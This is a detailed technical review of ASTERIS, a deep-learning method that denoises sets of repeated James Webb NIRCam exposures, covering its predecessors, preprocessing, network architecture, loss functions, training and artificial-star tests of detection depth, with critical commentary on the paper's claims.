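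Alexander Krull and colleagues published Noise2Void in 2019. It hides some pixels of the input by overwriting them with other values, and trains the network to predict the original noisy values from the surrounding pixels. The argument for noisy targets applies as long as the noise in a hidden pixel is independent of the noise in its neighbours. Neighbor2Neighbor, from 2021, divides the image into cells of two by two pixels and takes two adjacent pixels from each. One pixel of each pair goes into a smaller input image and the other goes into the target.

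Both methods assume that noise is independent between pixels, rather than between exposures. Resampling and 1/f noise often violate this assumption in astronomical images, and the network can learn the resulting patterns as signal. *Noisier2Noise* (2019) describes a way to handle spatially structured noise using single images, by adding more noise to the input and using the original noisy image as the target. But the user must know the noise well enough to imitate it.

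Compact sources are a second difficulty. On the grid that Guo and colleagues use, the core of a star's image in the F115W filter is about one pixel wide. The neighbouring pixels contain much less of the star's light, so they are a poor guide to the central pixel's value and do not really show the same thing.

Results with astronomical images have been mixed. In the simple-noise simulations of Vaheb and colleagues, Noise2Self, a close relative of Noise2Void, suppressed the signal along with the noise and left grid-like artefacts. Its mean squared error was higher than that of the untreated images. Stein's unbiased risk estimator (SURE) worked better. It needs no target, but it requires a known noise strength. SURE estimates the error from the difference between input and output, with a correction for how strongly each output pixel responds to a small change in its own input pixel. In the same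 simulations, training with SURE gave an error of 32.5, close to the 30.9 from training with noisy pairs.

On real data, the gain depended on the telescope. Vaheb and colleagues first trained a network on pairs of simulated space-telescope images, then adapted it with SURE. With its help, the share of catalogued objects found in Hubble images rose from 31% to 36%. In images from a telescope in Hawaii, the share rose only from 20.3% to 20.8%, and the share of false detections increased slightly. They attributed the weaker result to the blurring and brighter sky in ground-based images, which the simulations lacked.

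*Astronomical image denoising by self-supervised deep learning and restoration processes* (Liu, Quan and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that also works from single images. It builds on Self2Self, an earlier denoiser by Yuhui Quan and others that removes random pixels from an image and trains a network to predict them from the rest. To limit errors, Liu and colleagues restore the original value of any pixel that the network changed by more than a set threshold. Vaheb and colleagues, who did not test the method, object that such thresholds are arbitrary and that it could discard faint sources close to the noise.

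### Pairs from repeated exposures

Astronomers take repeated exposures anyway, so they can often avoid these compromises. In *Noise2Astro*, Zhang, Nord and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of training on noisy pairs of galaxy images, though the images were simulated. Each of the 1,000 pairs showed one galaxy twice, with different noise. For large, smooth galaxies, the network recovered 98% of the flux when the noise was photon noise and 96% when it followed a bell curve. It did worse near bright, sharp peaks, and the researchers concluded that the method suited faint, diffuse objects. Each network received one image at a time, so it could not compare exposures.

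The Tsinghua group had meanwhile developed a similar approach for microscopes. Biologists who film active nerve cells have to keep the light dim, so each frame is noisy. DeepCAD, which the group published in 2021, uses the odd-numbered frames as the input and the even-numbered frames as the target. The cells hardly change from one frame to the next, while the noise is new each time. The network also processes a block of frames at once, so it can use similarities between frames as well as between neighbouring pixels.

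If the cells change quickly, successive frames no longer show the same scene. SRDTrans, from 2023, therefore takes its input and targets from neighbouring pixels in the same frames, much as Neighbor2Neighbor does, and processes the video with a transformer. Xinyang Li, Jiamin Wu and Dai Qionghai worked on both microscope denoisers and also co-wrote the ASTERIS paper. That paper cites neither denoiser, so the idea that ASTERIS developed from them is an inference from the shared authors and similar design.

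This kind of training is easier with images of the sky than with images of a brain, because distant galaxies do not change between exposures. Any exposure can be paired with any other, so the network does not need to take a target from neighbouring pixels. ASTERIS takes eight exposures as the input and eight others of the same field as the target. It keeps Noise2Noise's weaker assumption, that noise is independent between exposures, and adds the block of frames used in microscopy. The network can therefore learn to remove noise correlated between neighbouring pixels, which Noise2Void would tend to preserve. Separate exposures also help it recognise glitches that occur in only one of them.

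Chen, Eriksen and colleagues (2026), in *The PAU Survey*, offer some independent evidence that repeated exposures are worth using. They applied Noise2Void to galaxy survey images taken through narrow filters, in which the faintest galaxies usually have an S/N below 3. The images looked cleaner, but the measured fluxes of faint galaxies most often came out at about 36% of their original values. This resembles the shrinkage in the example above, and Chen and colleagues attribute part of it to the network's learned tendency to produce smoother or fainter reconstructions. They also found that many of the network's predictions were negative, which lowered the average. Limiting negative outputs raised the most common ratio to 98%, so shrinkage towards the expected signal cannot be the whole explanation.

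However, the corrected network no longer made the fluxes more precise. Fluxes from two exposures of the same galaxy disagreed about as much as before. Chen and colleagues then trained the network further on some 15,000 pairs of repeated exposures, with one penalty for disagreement between the two fluxes and another for departing from the original flux. Without the second penalty, the network could have reduced the disagreement by making everything fainter. In the filter they studied most closely, the scatter fell by 47%, while the median flux stayed within about 3% of the original. The original fluxes are noisy, so this does not prove that the network recovers each galaxy's true flux.

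ASTERIS needs at least 16 exposures of the same field for training and normally eight for each image it cleans. Vaheb and colleagues consider this requirement and the computation needed for such a large network serious limitations, and they designed their own method to work on single exposures. They also criticize the amount of computation needed by another multi-exposure method from 2025, which fits a new network to every set of images. ASTERIS needs computationally intensive training only once for each type of detector and can then clean new fields from the same instrument without further training.

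## How ASTERIS processes a set of exposures

ASTERIS replaces one step of ordinary image processing, the averaging of exposures. Astronomers first calibrate and align the exposures as they would for a stack, and afterwards they search the combined image with the usual source-detection software.

### Calibrating each exposure

A NIRCam pixel collects charge throughout an exposure, and the camera reads the pixel several times without clearing the charge. The readings form a rising line, or ramp, and a steeper ramp means more light. Guo and colleagues turned these ramps into images with version 1.15.1 of STScI's standard software for James Webb data, keeping most of the default settings.

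*CEERS Epoch 1 NIRCam Imaging* (Bagley, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2022), a report on one of the telescope's earliest surveys, describes the software's first stage. This stage flags saturated pixels, subtracts a fixed electronic offset and the dark current (charge that builds up without any light), and corrects for pixels whose response changes as they fill. A cosmic ray appears as a sudden jump in the ramp. The software leaves out the jump and fits a straight line to the remaining readings, and the slope gives the pixel's brightness in counts per second. Guo and colleagues set it to treat any jump above 3σ as a cosmic ray. A low threshold catches weak hits but also discards some good readings.

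Some particle hits leave large round patches that astronomers call snowballs. Bagley and colleagues found that three dithered exposures were too few to remove snowballs from a stack, so they masked the patches in each exposure before stacking.

The second stage corrects for differences in sensitivity between pixels and converts the counts to physical units. Guo and colleagues then subtracted the 1/f stripes separately for each amplifier, because a detector has several of these readout circuits and each drifts independently. They handled scattered light and the background with procedures from earlier work, including the survey by Bagley and her team.

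Stripes, scattered light and background all add to the light from the sources, so astronomers can model them and subtract the models. *JADES Initial Data Release for the Hubble Ultra Deep Field* (2023) describes this process for another set of deep images. The JADES team divided each image into boxes of 256 by 256 pixels, measured the typical brightness of each box, smoothed the resulting coarse map and subtracted it. At short wavelengths each box is about 8 arcseconds wide, so subtracting the map leaves much of the unevenness on smaller scales. The team also fitted and subtracted a template of the faint patches of scattered light known as wisps, and finally subtracted a model of the stripes.

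### Building the cube

Guo and colleagues aligned the exposures using catalogued positions from the JADES survey for the field where they searched for distant galaxies, and from a ground-based survey for the other fields. The software then resamples every exposure onto the common 0.04-arcsecond grid.

NIRCam has separate detectors for wavelengths below and above about 2.4 μm. Their pixels are about 0.031 and 0.063 arcseconds wide, respectively, so the grid is slightly coarser than the short-wavelength pixels and finer than the long-wavelength ones. Each long-wavelength pixel covers about 2.5 grid pixels, so neighbouring grid pixels share more of their error at long wavelengths.

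The aligned exposures form a cube with two axes for position on the sky and a third for exposure number. Guo and colleagues call the third axis temporal, though the order of the exposures gives no information about unchanging galaxies. A typical cube holds eight exposures of 1,650 by 1,650 pixels, or 21.8 million values. It covers an area 66 arcseconds on a side, roughly the field of one short-wavelength detector.

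### Setting the bright pixels aside

A star of magnitude 20 is about 25,000 times as bright as a galaxy of magnitude 31, and both can appear in the same field. If training penalises squared error, a 1% error on the star adds about 62,500 times as much to the penalty as missing the galaxy. A network trained on such images would mostly learn to reproduce stars.

ASTERIS avoids this by working only on faint values. The software uses a single σ for the whole cube, putting values above 3σ into a bright part and the rest into a faint part. According to Guo, only the faint part is used for training; the methods summary in the preprint has this the wrong way round. The network also cleans only the faint part when astronomers apply it to new data.

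The 3σ threshold applies to single exposures. A pixel at 3σ in each of eight exposures has an S/N of 8.5 in their average, so ordinary stacking shows it clearly. Noise alone pushes about 0.13% of empty-sky values above 3σ, or about 29,000 in a typical cube. Leftover cosmic-ray hits also end up in the bright part. Noise peaks and cosmic rays rarely affect the same pixel in more than one exposure, so the software combines the bright part with a median across exposures, which removes most of them.

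Noise splits the readings of a pixel near the threshold between the two parts. If the pixel's true value is 2.8σ, about 42% of its readings fall in the bright part. This could leave a visible seam around every bright source. Guo and colleagues checked for a seam by plotting brightness along lines that cross from faint to bright regions in a real image, and found no break.

They also trained versions of ASTERIS with other thresholds and compared them using artificial sources. They measured completeness, the fraction of real sources that the search detects, and purity, the fraction of detections that are real.

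| Treatment of bright values | S/N at the threshold in a stack of eight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | – | Completeness and purity both much lower |
| No clipping, Poisson loss | – | Better than plain training without clipping, worse than 3σ on both measures |
| 2σ | 5.7 | More outlying pixels in the cleaned image |
| 3σ | 8.5 | Best overall |
| 5σ | 14.1 | Slightly lower purity than 3σ |

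A 2σ threshold excludes too many pixels from the network. This does little harm on empty sky, because in a field of 2.7 million pixels only about one would exceed 2σ by chance in five or more of the eight exposures. But around sources, many pixels have true values near 2σ, and they go into the final image without denoising. Guo and colleagues attribute most of the outliers to these regions.

The Poisson loss was an attempt to keep the bright pixels without letting them dominate. Photon counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. For a predicted count $\hat{g}$ and an observed count $g$, the loss and its slope are

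$$\mathcal{L} = \hat{g} - g\log\hat{g} + \log(g!), \qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\hat{g}} = \frac{\hat{g}-g}{\hat{g}}$$

The slope of the loss determines how strongly an error changes the network's settings. With squared error, a 10-count error has the same effect on a pixel of 100 counts as on one of 10,000, but with the Poisson loss, its effect on the brighter pixel is 100 times weaker. Weighting the errors by flux gave a similar improvement. One likely weakness of the Poisson loss is that its formula describes raw counts, which are never negative, while roughly half the empty pixels are negative after the background is subtracted.

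The last step of preparation puts the faint values on a common scale. If $X_i$ is a value in exposure $i$, and μ and σ are the median and standard deviation across the images, the network receives

$$Z_i = \frac{X_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

After rescaling, a pixel 0.3σ above the median has a value of 0.3 in every filter and programme. This helps because exposures in the training data last from about 840 to 2,750 seconds. Rescaling cannot make them fully alike, because short exposures contain relatively more read noise and long ones relatively more photon noise.

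### A network that shrinks and enlarges the image

During training, the network receives blocks of 1 × 8 × 128 × 128 numbers: one channel (brightness), eight exposures, and 128 by 128 pixels. The first layers turn the brightness channel into many channels, each of which records how strongly some pattern occurs at every point in the block. The network learns these patterns during training.

The basic operation is a convolution, which replaces each value with a weighted sum of the values around it. Each sum covers three pixels by three pixels by three exposures. The weights are the same everywhere in the block, so ASTERIS processes a galaxy the same way wherever it lies.

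A convolution three pixels wide reaches only one pixel to each side, and ten in a row reach ten pixels, or 0.4 arcseconds. A noise stripe can cross an entire detector, so a network of plain convolutions would need many layers before its estimate for one pixel could use the whole length of the stripe inside a patch.

The network's overall shape solves part of this problem. It is a three-dimensional version of the U-Net, which Olaf Ronneberger and colleagues introduced in 2015 for biomedical images. The first half, the encoder, repeatedly shrinks the image while adding channels, and the second half, the decoder, enlarges it again. After a few rounds of shrinking, neighbouring pixels are much farther apart on the sky, so small convolutions can detect large structures.

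ASTERIS takes its building blocks from *Restormer* (2021), a transformer for restoring large photographs. Restormer's encoder reduces height and width by a factor of eight and increases the number of channels eightfold, according to *Efficient Transformer for High Resolution Image Motion Deblurring* (2025). A patch of 128 by 128 pixels would shrink to a 16 by 16 grid, with each grid position covering 0.32 arcseconds on a side.

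Shrinking the images loses fine detail, which would be a serious problem for stars whose cores are about one pixel wide. A U-Net therefore has skip connections, which pass the encoder's output at each size directly to the decoder at the same size. The decoder can then combine broad context from the small image with exact positions from the large one.

### Attention across channels

Besides having a short reach, convolutions use the same weights whatever the image contains. Transformers get around both limitations with attention, an operation that calculates new weights for every input.

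In the usual form of attention, the network compares every position with every other position, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of positions. One training block has 8 × 128 × 128 = 131,072 positions, so a full table would have about 17 billion entries. At four bytes per entry, one table would take up 69 gigabytes, and the processors that Guo and colleagues used had 40 gigabytes of memory each.

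*Restormer* compares channels instead of positions. With 48 channels, for example, the table has only 2,304 entries, however large the image is. The network first makes three versions of its channels, called queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$. If $p$ stands for a position in the block, it then calculates

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_p Q_i(p)\,K_j(p)\right), \qquad O_i(p) = \sum_j A_{ij}\,V_j(p)$$

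The sum over $p$ is large if query channel $i$ and key channel $j$ tend to be strong in the same places. *NTIRE 2022 Challenge on Efficient Super-Resolution* (2022), a report on a competition to enlarge images, describes this step as computing a covariance between features. The number α sets the scale, and the softmax function turns each row of the table into positive weights that add up to one. Each output channel $O_i$ is then a mixture of the value channels in these proportions.

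The sum runs over the whole block, so the proportions depend on every pixel in every exposure. Attention therefore lets the full patch inform each pixel, rather than only a small neighbourhood. Suppose one channel responds to horizontal streaks. In a patch full of streaks, that channel would strongly affect the table, and the network could use a mixture that suppresses streaks everywhere in the patch. In a clean patch, the mixture could be different.

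However, attention across channels provides distant information only as a summary. It applies the same mixture of channels at every position, so one position cannot draw directly on another particular position far away, as transformers usually allow. The summary can show that a patch has many streaks, but convolutions still have to determine whether a given pixel lies on one.

Restormer therefore also includes small depth-wise convolutions in the attention block. They filter each channel separately and add information about each pixel's surroundings to the queries, keys and values before the attention is computed. *Deeper, Sharper, Faster* (2024), which applies Restormer to galaxy images, describes the attention as providing global context and the convolutions as providing local context. ASTERIS extends both the attention and the convolutions to three dimensions, so the local context includes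 neighbouring exposures.

Guo and colleagues call the block "multi-deconvolved-head transposed attention", a name that can mislead astronomers, who use "deconvolution" to mean undoing a telescope's blur. The "Dconv" in the original name refers to the depth-wise convolutions, and the block does not sharpen the image by reversing the PSF.

### The gated block

After each attention block comes a gated block, which controls which features continue through the network. It sends the features along two parallel paths and multiplies the results, element by element:

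$$\text{output} = \mathrm{GELU}(a)\times b$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are two different weighted combinations of the same features. GELU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative numbers into almost zero. If $a = 3$ and $b = 2$, the output is 5.99. If $a = -3$ and $b = 2$, it is −0.008. So $a$ acts as a gate that controls how much of $b$ passes through at each pixel.

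Guo and colleagues chose this design because the sky background dominates the signal around faint sources. Most of what the convolutions pick up in such an image is unrelated to galaxies, and the gate lets the network discard it before the later layers.

### How eight frames become one

Another attention block near the output combines features across both the image and the exposures. The network then produces eight cleaned frames, one for each input exposure, and the final image of the faint part is their average.

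Each of the eight cleaned frames draws on all eight exposures, so the frames are not independent measurements. Their errors are largely the same, and averaging the frames does not reduce the noise by another factor of $\sqrt{8}$. An astronomer who estimated a source's uncertainty from the scatter between the frames would get a number that is far too small.

Guo states that the architecture requires an even number of exposures, which suggests the network also halves the exposure axis at some stage. The team chose eight to suit the nine dithered positions of a typical deep James Webb survey and to limit the memory the network needs.

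A three-dimensional convolution treats the fourth and fifth exposures as neighbours but not the first and eighth, although their order is arbitrary. Reordering the exposures might therefore change the network's results. Guo and colleagues shuffled the exposures in several ways and found almost the same number of detections each time, probably because the network was trained on exposures in random order.

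### Two measures of error

The loss that compares the eight input exposures, once cleaned, with the eight target exposures has two terms. Let $\hat{X}_i$ be the cleaned frame for input exposure $i$, $Y_i$ the target exposure paired with it, and $M = 8$ the number of exposures. The average loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{avg}} = \left\|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\hat{X}_i - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}Y_i\right\|_2^2$$

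and the frame loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{frame}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left\|\hat{X}_i - Y_i\right\|_1$$

The bars with a 2 stand for the sum of squared differences over all pixels, and those with a 1 for the sum of absolute differences. The average loss compares the mean of the cleaned frames with the mean of the targets. The frame loss compares each cleaned frame with a single target exposure. Training minimises

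$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{avg}} + 0.125\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{frame}}$$

Guo and colleagues write these formulas with the symbol for the input exposures, but the losses must compare the network's outputs with the targets, because a loss containing only inputs and targets would not change with the network's settings.

The average loss has the stronger influence on the final image. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with σ = 1, as it roughly does after normalisation, and all eight cleaned frames are too bright by a small amount δ. The average loss then rises by δ² per pixel, while the weighted frame loss rises by only about 0.05δ². If instead four frames are too bright by δ and four are too faint by δ, the errors cancel in the mean and the average loss doesn't change. Only the frame loss penalises such errors. Without it, the individual frames could differ greatly from the true scene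 as long as their mean stayed right.

According to Guo and colleagues, the average loss improves completeness because it reduces background fluctuations in the output, which makes faint sources stand out more. The target for this loss is also less noisy than a single exposure because it is the average of eight.

They credit the frame loss with improving purity, because minimizing absolute error pulls the network's output towards the median, which is less sensitive to outliers than the mean. A glitch in one target exposure therefore has less influence on what the network learns, and fewer glitches appear as false sources.

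For faint sources, the choice between mean and median makes little direct difference. If a source would add 0.3σ to a pixel in each exposure, and the input implies a 10% chance that the source is there, the mean of the possible target values is 0.0300σ and their median is 0.0297σ. If the frame loss improves purity, it probably does so by resisting glitches or by controlling the individual frames, not by suppressing faint sources more strongly.

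To test the balance between the two loss terms, Guo and colleagues trained five versions of ASTERIS. One used only the average loss and one used only the frame loss. The other three used both, with the frame loss given a weight of 0.0125, 0.125 or 1.25. The team compared the versions on artificial sources using the F-score, which combines completeness and purity. The three versions with both terms had similar F-scores despite the hundredfold range of weights, and all three did better than either version with a single term.

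With the frame loss alone, the error fell in two steep drops, each followed by a plateau. The team thinks the network learned coarse structure first and fine structure later, as researchers had seen in other image networks. If so, stopping training on the first plateau would produce a network that blurs sources.

### Training data and cost

The training images came from GLIMPSE, from two programmes that observed the JADES Origins Field, and from a survey of the Hubble Ultra Deep Field in narrower filters. Guo and colleagues trained one network for wavelengths below 2.5 μm and another for those above it, because the detectors for the two ranges have different characteristics.

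ASTERIS's developers cut the images into 120,000 cubes of 8 × 128 × 128 values, which make 60,000 pairs of input and target. Before each epoch, or full pass through the training data, the software draws new exposures at random for every patch. A field with 16 exposures allows 12,870 ways to choose the input set, with the rest as the target. GLIMPSE, with 168 exposures in some filters, allows about 10²⁶ ways to choose both sets. The network therefore almost never trains on the same combination of noise twice, which makes it harder to memorise the noise in a particular set. The software also flips and rotates the patches at random.

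Each training step processes 12 pairs, so an epoch takes 5,000 steps. Each of the two networks converged within 10 epochs, which took about 26 hours on four Nvidia A100 processors with 40 gigabytes of memory each. That is just under two seconds per step and about 104 processor-hours in total per network.

Guo and colleagues separated their test images from the training data mostly by detector. In F115W, for instance, they trained on the GLIMPSE exposures from five of the eight short-wavelength detectors and held back the other three. No exposure appears in both sets, but the three detectors contributed training images in other filters, and because GLIMPSE observed a single field, those images probably show many of the same galaxies as the test images. This overlap cannot help the network find artificial sources that the team added later, but it makes tests on real galaxies somewhat less independent.

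The training data also included images of the JADES Origins Field in most filters, and the team later searched this field for distant galaxies. A network that trains repeatedly on one field could memorise parts of it. Redrawing the exposures does not stop the network from memorising features that all of them share, whether real galaxies or leftover background. Extensive memorisation seems unlikely with only 10 epochs and so many patches, but a comparison with a network trained without that field would settle the question.

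### Cleaning a new field

To clean a new set of eight exposures, the software repeats the 3σ split and the normalisation, then divides the faint part into patches that fit in the processors' memory. Guo and colleagues processed a field of 1,650 by 1,650 pixels in 18.1 seconds on the same four processors, using patches of 800 by 800 pixels. At that speed, the whole JADES Origins Field, with about 20 million pixels in each of 14 filters, would take roughly half an hour.

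These patches have 39 times the area of the training patches. The network can process them because neither the convolutions nor the table of channel weights depends on the size of the image. But the table now summarises a region 32 arcseconds wide instead of 5, so a small cluster of streaks that would have affected the mixture in a training patch may have little effect here. The results of the tests on full-sized fields reflect any loss of quality from this change.

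After the network produces its output, the software reverses the normalisation by multiplying each value by σ and adding μ, which restores the physical units. It then puts back the bright part, which it had combined by taking the median across exposures.

In the final image, the network has therefore cleaned the faint pixels, while the bright ones come almost directly from the telescope. With eight exposures and bell-curve noise, a median scatters about 16% more than a mean, so the bright pixels are slightly noisier than in an ordinary stack. This matters little for sources so far above the noise, but the smooth background around a bright galaxy is a misleading guide to the uncertainty in its centre.

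Other groups can repeat or adapt these steps. Guo lists a public GitHub repository with the Python code, along with archived copies of the version used in the paper, demonstration data, and trained networks for NIRCam and the Subaru camera.

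## Tests with artificial sources added to real images

Nobody has a complete list of the faint objects in a real image, so searching the image can't show how many the software missed. Astronomers therefore add artificial stars of known position and brightness to real data, run the normal search and see which ones it finds. Guo and colleagues tested ASTERIS this way with 50,000 artificial stars. The main result reported for ASTERIS, a detection limit about one magnitude fainter than stacking's, comes from this test.

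### How the test works

The test uses real noise from the 168 exposures that GLIMPSE took through the F115W filter, as recorded by one of NIRCam's eight short-wavelength detectors. Guo and colleagues resampled the exposures onto their usual grid of 0.04-arcsecond pixels and ran Source Extractor to mark the visible sources. They then chose a square of 128 by 128 pixels, about 5 arcseconds on a side, in which it had found none.

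Next they picked eight of the 168 exposures at random, cut the square out of each and added 25 artificial stars. They repeated this 2,000 times with a new random choice of exposures. The same eight exposures were very unlikely to come up twice, because there are about 1.3 × 10¹³ ways to choose eight out of 168. The paper gives 6 × 10¹⁵, which is too high.

The artificial stars are point sources whose shape comes from a simulation of James Webb's optics. Their magnitudes range from 27.5 to 31.5. To get a realistic mix of magnitudes, Guo and colleagues fitted a cubic curve to the number of sources detected at each magnitude in the JADES Origins Field. Surveys miss many of the faintest sources, so the curve may understate how common they are.

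Each method turns the eight exposures into one image, and Source Extractor searches all the images with the same settings. It reports a source wherever at least eight connected pixels exceed 0.5σ. A detection counts as true if its reported position lies within one pixel of an artificial star, and as false otherwise. A false detection at a random position has only about a 0.5% chance of falling that close to one of the 25 stars, so chance matches hardly affect the results. However, if Source Extractor finds a star but places it 1.5 pixels from its true position, the result counts as both a missed star and a false detection.

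### Completeness, purity and the F-score

Let $TP$ be the number of artificial stars that the search finds, $FN$ the number it misses and $FP$ the number of false detections. Completeness $C$, purity $P$ and the F-score are then

$$C = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad P = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad F = \frac{2CP}{C+P} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

If a search finds 90 of 100 stars and also reports 10 false ones, completeness, purity and the F-score are all 0.9. A more lenient search might find 98 of the stars but also report 98 false ones. Completeness rises to 0.98 and purity falls to 0.5, which gives an F-score of 0.66. A method therefore can't get a high F-score by doing well on only one measure. The F-score also gives missed stars and false detections equal weight, which may not suit a search for rare objects, where a few false detections can outnumber the real ones.

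Purity depends on how many stars there are to find. The test has 25 in each square, or about 3,400 per square arcminute. If a method finds 90 real stars and 10 false ones, its purity is 90%. With half as many stars in the same noise, it would find about 45 real ones but still report 10 false ones, and its purity would fall to 82%. The purities from this test therefore don't apply directly to a real field, although the comparison between methods is less sensitive to the number of stars.

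### Gains over stacking

The table shows how much fainter sources can be with each method than with a stack of the same eight exposures before performance drops below the given level.

| Level | Noise2Noise | ASTERIS | Exposures a stack would need to match ASTERIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% completeness | 0.1 mag | about 1.0 mag | about 50 |
| 90% purity | about 0.5 mag | more than 1.5 mag | more than 125 |
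| F-score of 0.9 | about 0.3 mag | about 1.7 mag | about 180 |

The gains for ASTERIS come from Guo's report in *Science*. The second and third figures for Noise2Noise follow from ASTERIS's reported lead of 1.0 magnitude in purity and 1.4 in F-score. The last column uses the square-root law for stacking, under which reaching one magnitude fainter takes 6.3 times the exposure. In this test, that would mean nearly 12 hours of observation instead of just under two.

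The F-score gain of 1.7 magnitudes probably overstates the improvement in depth. Stacking all 168 GLIMPSE exposures should reach 1.65 magnitudes deeper than stacking eight, so a gain of 1.7 would mean that ASTERIS reaches deeper with eight exposures than a stack does with 168. More likely, the stack of eight has unusually low purity in this test, which lowers its F-score. The paper's abstract gives the more cautious figure of 1.0 magnitude for both completeness and purity.

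### One threshold for every image

The low detection threshold, 0.5σ, may explain much of the stack's poor purity. If the noise in each pixel is independent and follows a bell curve, about 31% of empty pixels exceed that threshold, and groups of eight connected ones form quite often by chance. Guo and colleagues set the threshold low to detect as many sources as possible and so measure completeness better. In their search for distant galaxies they used 1.3σ, which only about 10% of empty pixels would exceed.

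The same 0.5σ threshold also corresponds to a fainter brightness in a denoised image, because σ is smaller there. The noise also no longer follows a bell curve. If most of the sky is nearly flat and a few bumps remain, the bumps account for most of σ, and far fewer than 31% of the empty pixels may exceed 0.5σ. Identical settings may therefore not suit each method equally well.

ASTERIS had higher purity and completeness than the plain stack at the same threshold. Raising the threshold normally improves purity but lowers completeness, and lowering it does the reverse, so the stack should still do worse than ASTERIS on at least one measure if its threshold is changed. This is a good argument that ASTERIS has a real advantage over the stack, but it doesn't show how large that advantage is.

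However, the argument may fail at very low thresholds. When nearly a third of the empty pixels exceed the threshold, some will touch a real star's pixels, and Source Extractor will treat them as part of the star. This can shift the star's measured position, perhaps by more than the one pixel that the matching rule allows. Raising the threshold could then improve the stack's completeness as well as its purity.

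Astronomers usually apply a matched filter to a stack before searching it. Source Extractor can do this, but Guo and colleagues don't mention a filter when they describe their settings. A fairer test would apply a matched filter to the stack, adjust each method's threshold until 90% of its detections were real, and compare completeness at each magnitude.

Other work suggests that the detection method can noticeably affect completeness. *Assessing the Impact of Source Confusion for GREX-PLUS based on Deep JWST* (2026) compares simulated images for GREX-PLUS, a proposed infrared space telescope, with an existing survey by the Spitzer telescope. The simulated images are deeper and have higher completeness at the faint end. The Spitzer survey's completeness starts to rise at sources about a magnitude brighter, but catches up as sources get brighter still. The paper tentatively attributes this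 to the survey's detection method, which can achieve higher completeness than a simple search with Source Extractor.

### Comparison with other denoisers

Besides stacking and Noise2Noise, Guo and colleagues compared ASTERIS with Gaussian smoothing, BM3D, BM4D and Neighbor2Neighbor. They report that ASTERIS left less scatter in the background and found more of the artificial stars. They give gains in magnitudes only over stacking and Noise2Noise, and show the other comparisons as F-score curves.

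Gaussian smoothing is the closest of these to a matched filter, but its kernel is more than twice as wide as the core of the telescope's PSF. If both were bell curves, this mismatch would lose at least a fifth of the achievable S/N, or roughly a quarter of a magnitude. A real PSF has broad wings as well as a narrow core, so the actual loss could be different. The comparison still doesn't show how a well-chosen filter would have done.

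Noise2Noise offers some indirect evidence that a matched filter wouldn't help much, and that most of ASTERIS's gain comes from having the separate exposures as input. In this comparison, Noise2Noise used a version of the Restormer architecture, on which ASTERIS is also based, but it received a finished stack instead of eight separate exposures. (The team also tried applying it to each exposure before stacking.) A network that can use neighbouring pixels in a stack should be able to learn something at least as good as a matched filter, yet Noise2Noise improved the 90% completeness limit by only 0.1 magnitudes.

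ASTERIS's lead over Noise2Noise can be credited to its use of separate exposures only if both methods were trained with the same treatment of bright pixels. ASTERIS did much worse on both completeness and purity when its developers trained it without setting aside the values above 3σ. Guo and colleagues don't say whether they set these values aside when training Noise2Noise. If they didn't, part of ASTERIS's lead comes from the treatment of bright pixels, and Noise2Noise could gain from the same treatment. To isolate the effect of separate exposures, one could train and test the ASTERIS network with the same finished stack in all eight input frames, keeping the clipping and loss terms unchanged.

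The theory of stacking gives another reason for such a test. Zackay and Ofek proved that separate exposures would give a network no advantage over a good stack if the noise were Gaussian and uncorrelated. A lead of 0.9 magnitudes in completeness over a network that sees only the stack would therefore mean that real NIRCam noise is far from this ideal, or that the two networks differ in some other way. The published results don't show how much of the gain comes from handling glitches such as weak cosmic-ray hits.

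The comparison also leaves out the denoiser that Liu and colleagues developed specifically for astronomical images, although the ASTERIS paper cites it among earlier methods. It couldn't compare exposures as ASTERIS does, but it would have been a more specialised baseline than BM3D or Neighbor2Neighbor, which come from general image processing.

### Whether the stars keep their shape

A denoiser can make stars easier to find by smearing them out, as Gaussian smoothing does. To check for this, Guo and colleagues extracted the PSF from the output of each method and averaged it in rings around the centre to get a profile of brightness against radius. They compared the profiles from ASTERIS and Noise2Noise with the one from stacking using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two sets of values. The test's p-value is the probability of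 a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution.

Guo interprets the p-value of 0.9 for ASTERIS as no statistically significant difference, and the p-value below 0.05 for Noise2Noise as a loss of resolution.

A high p-value may mean only that the test is too weak to tell two PSFs apart, not that they are identical. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is weak when there are few values. If each profile had ten points, for example, the gap would need to reach 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1, before the p-value fell below 0.05. The p-value also has no exact meaning here, because the test assumes random samples and the points along a profile aren't random. The test evidently did detect the change that Noise2Noise made, which is some reassurance, but a direct comparison of widths would be more useful, such as a statement that ASTERIS broadens a star by no more than 5%.

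The test may also mostly reflect brighter stars. PSFEx, the program that extracted the PSFs, normally builds its model from sources with a high S/N. Guo and colleagues note that in this test, stars of magnitude 30 or brighter can have some pixels above 3σ in a single exposure, and those pixels bypass the network. If PSFEx relied mostly on such stars, part of the core of the measured PSF never went through ASTERIS. The good match with stacking would then provide little evidence about stars of magnitude 31, which the network processes almost entirely and which are the reason for using it.

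### Whether the stars keep their brightness

For the brightness test, Guo and colleagues placed a circle with a radius of 0.14 arcseconds at the known position of each artificial star. The circle covers about 38 pixels and contains about 83% of the star's light. They compared the measured magnitude with the true one and found no evidence of a systematic error with ASTERIS. For faint stars, the ASTERIS measurements were slightly more precise than those from the stack.

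Measuring at the known positions matters because a test of only the detected stars would leave out any that the network had dimmed too much to find, making the results look better than they should. The supplement describes measurements at the true positions, which avoids this problem. In *Science*, however, Guo describes the circles as lying around the identified sources. The supplement probably gives the actual procedure, because the plot covers all 50,000 stars.

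The absence of a systematic error is somewhat surprising, because training with squared error tends to dim the faintest sources. Several things could explain it. Eight exposures provide more evidence than one, and the circle collects light that the network has moved from a star's central pixel to its neighbours. Stars brighter than magnitude 30 partly bypass the network. A loss confined to the faintest half magnitude could also be hard to see among the scatter of individual measurements, and Guo and colleagues don't give the average error for the faintest stars.

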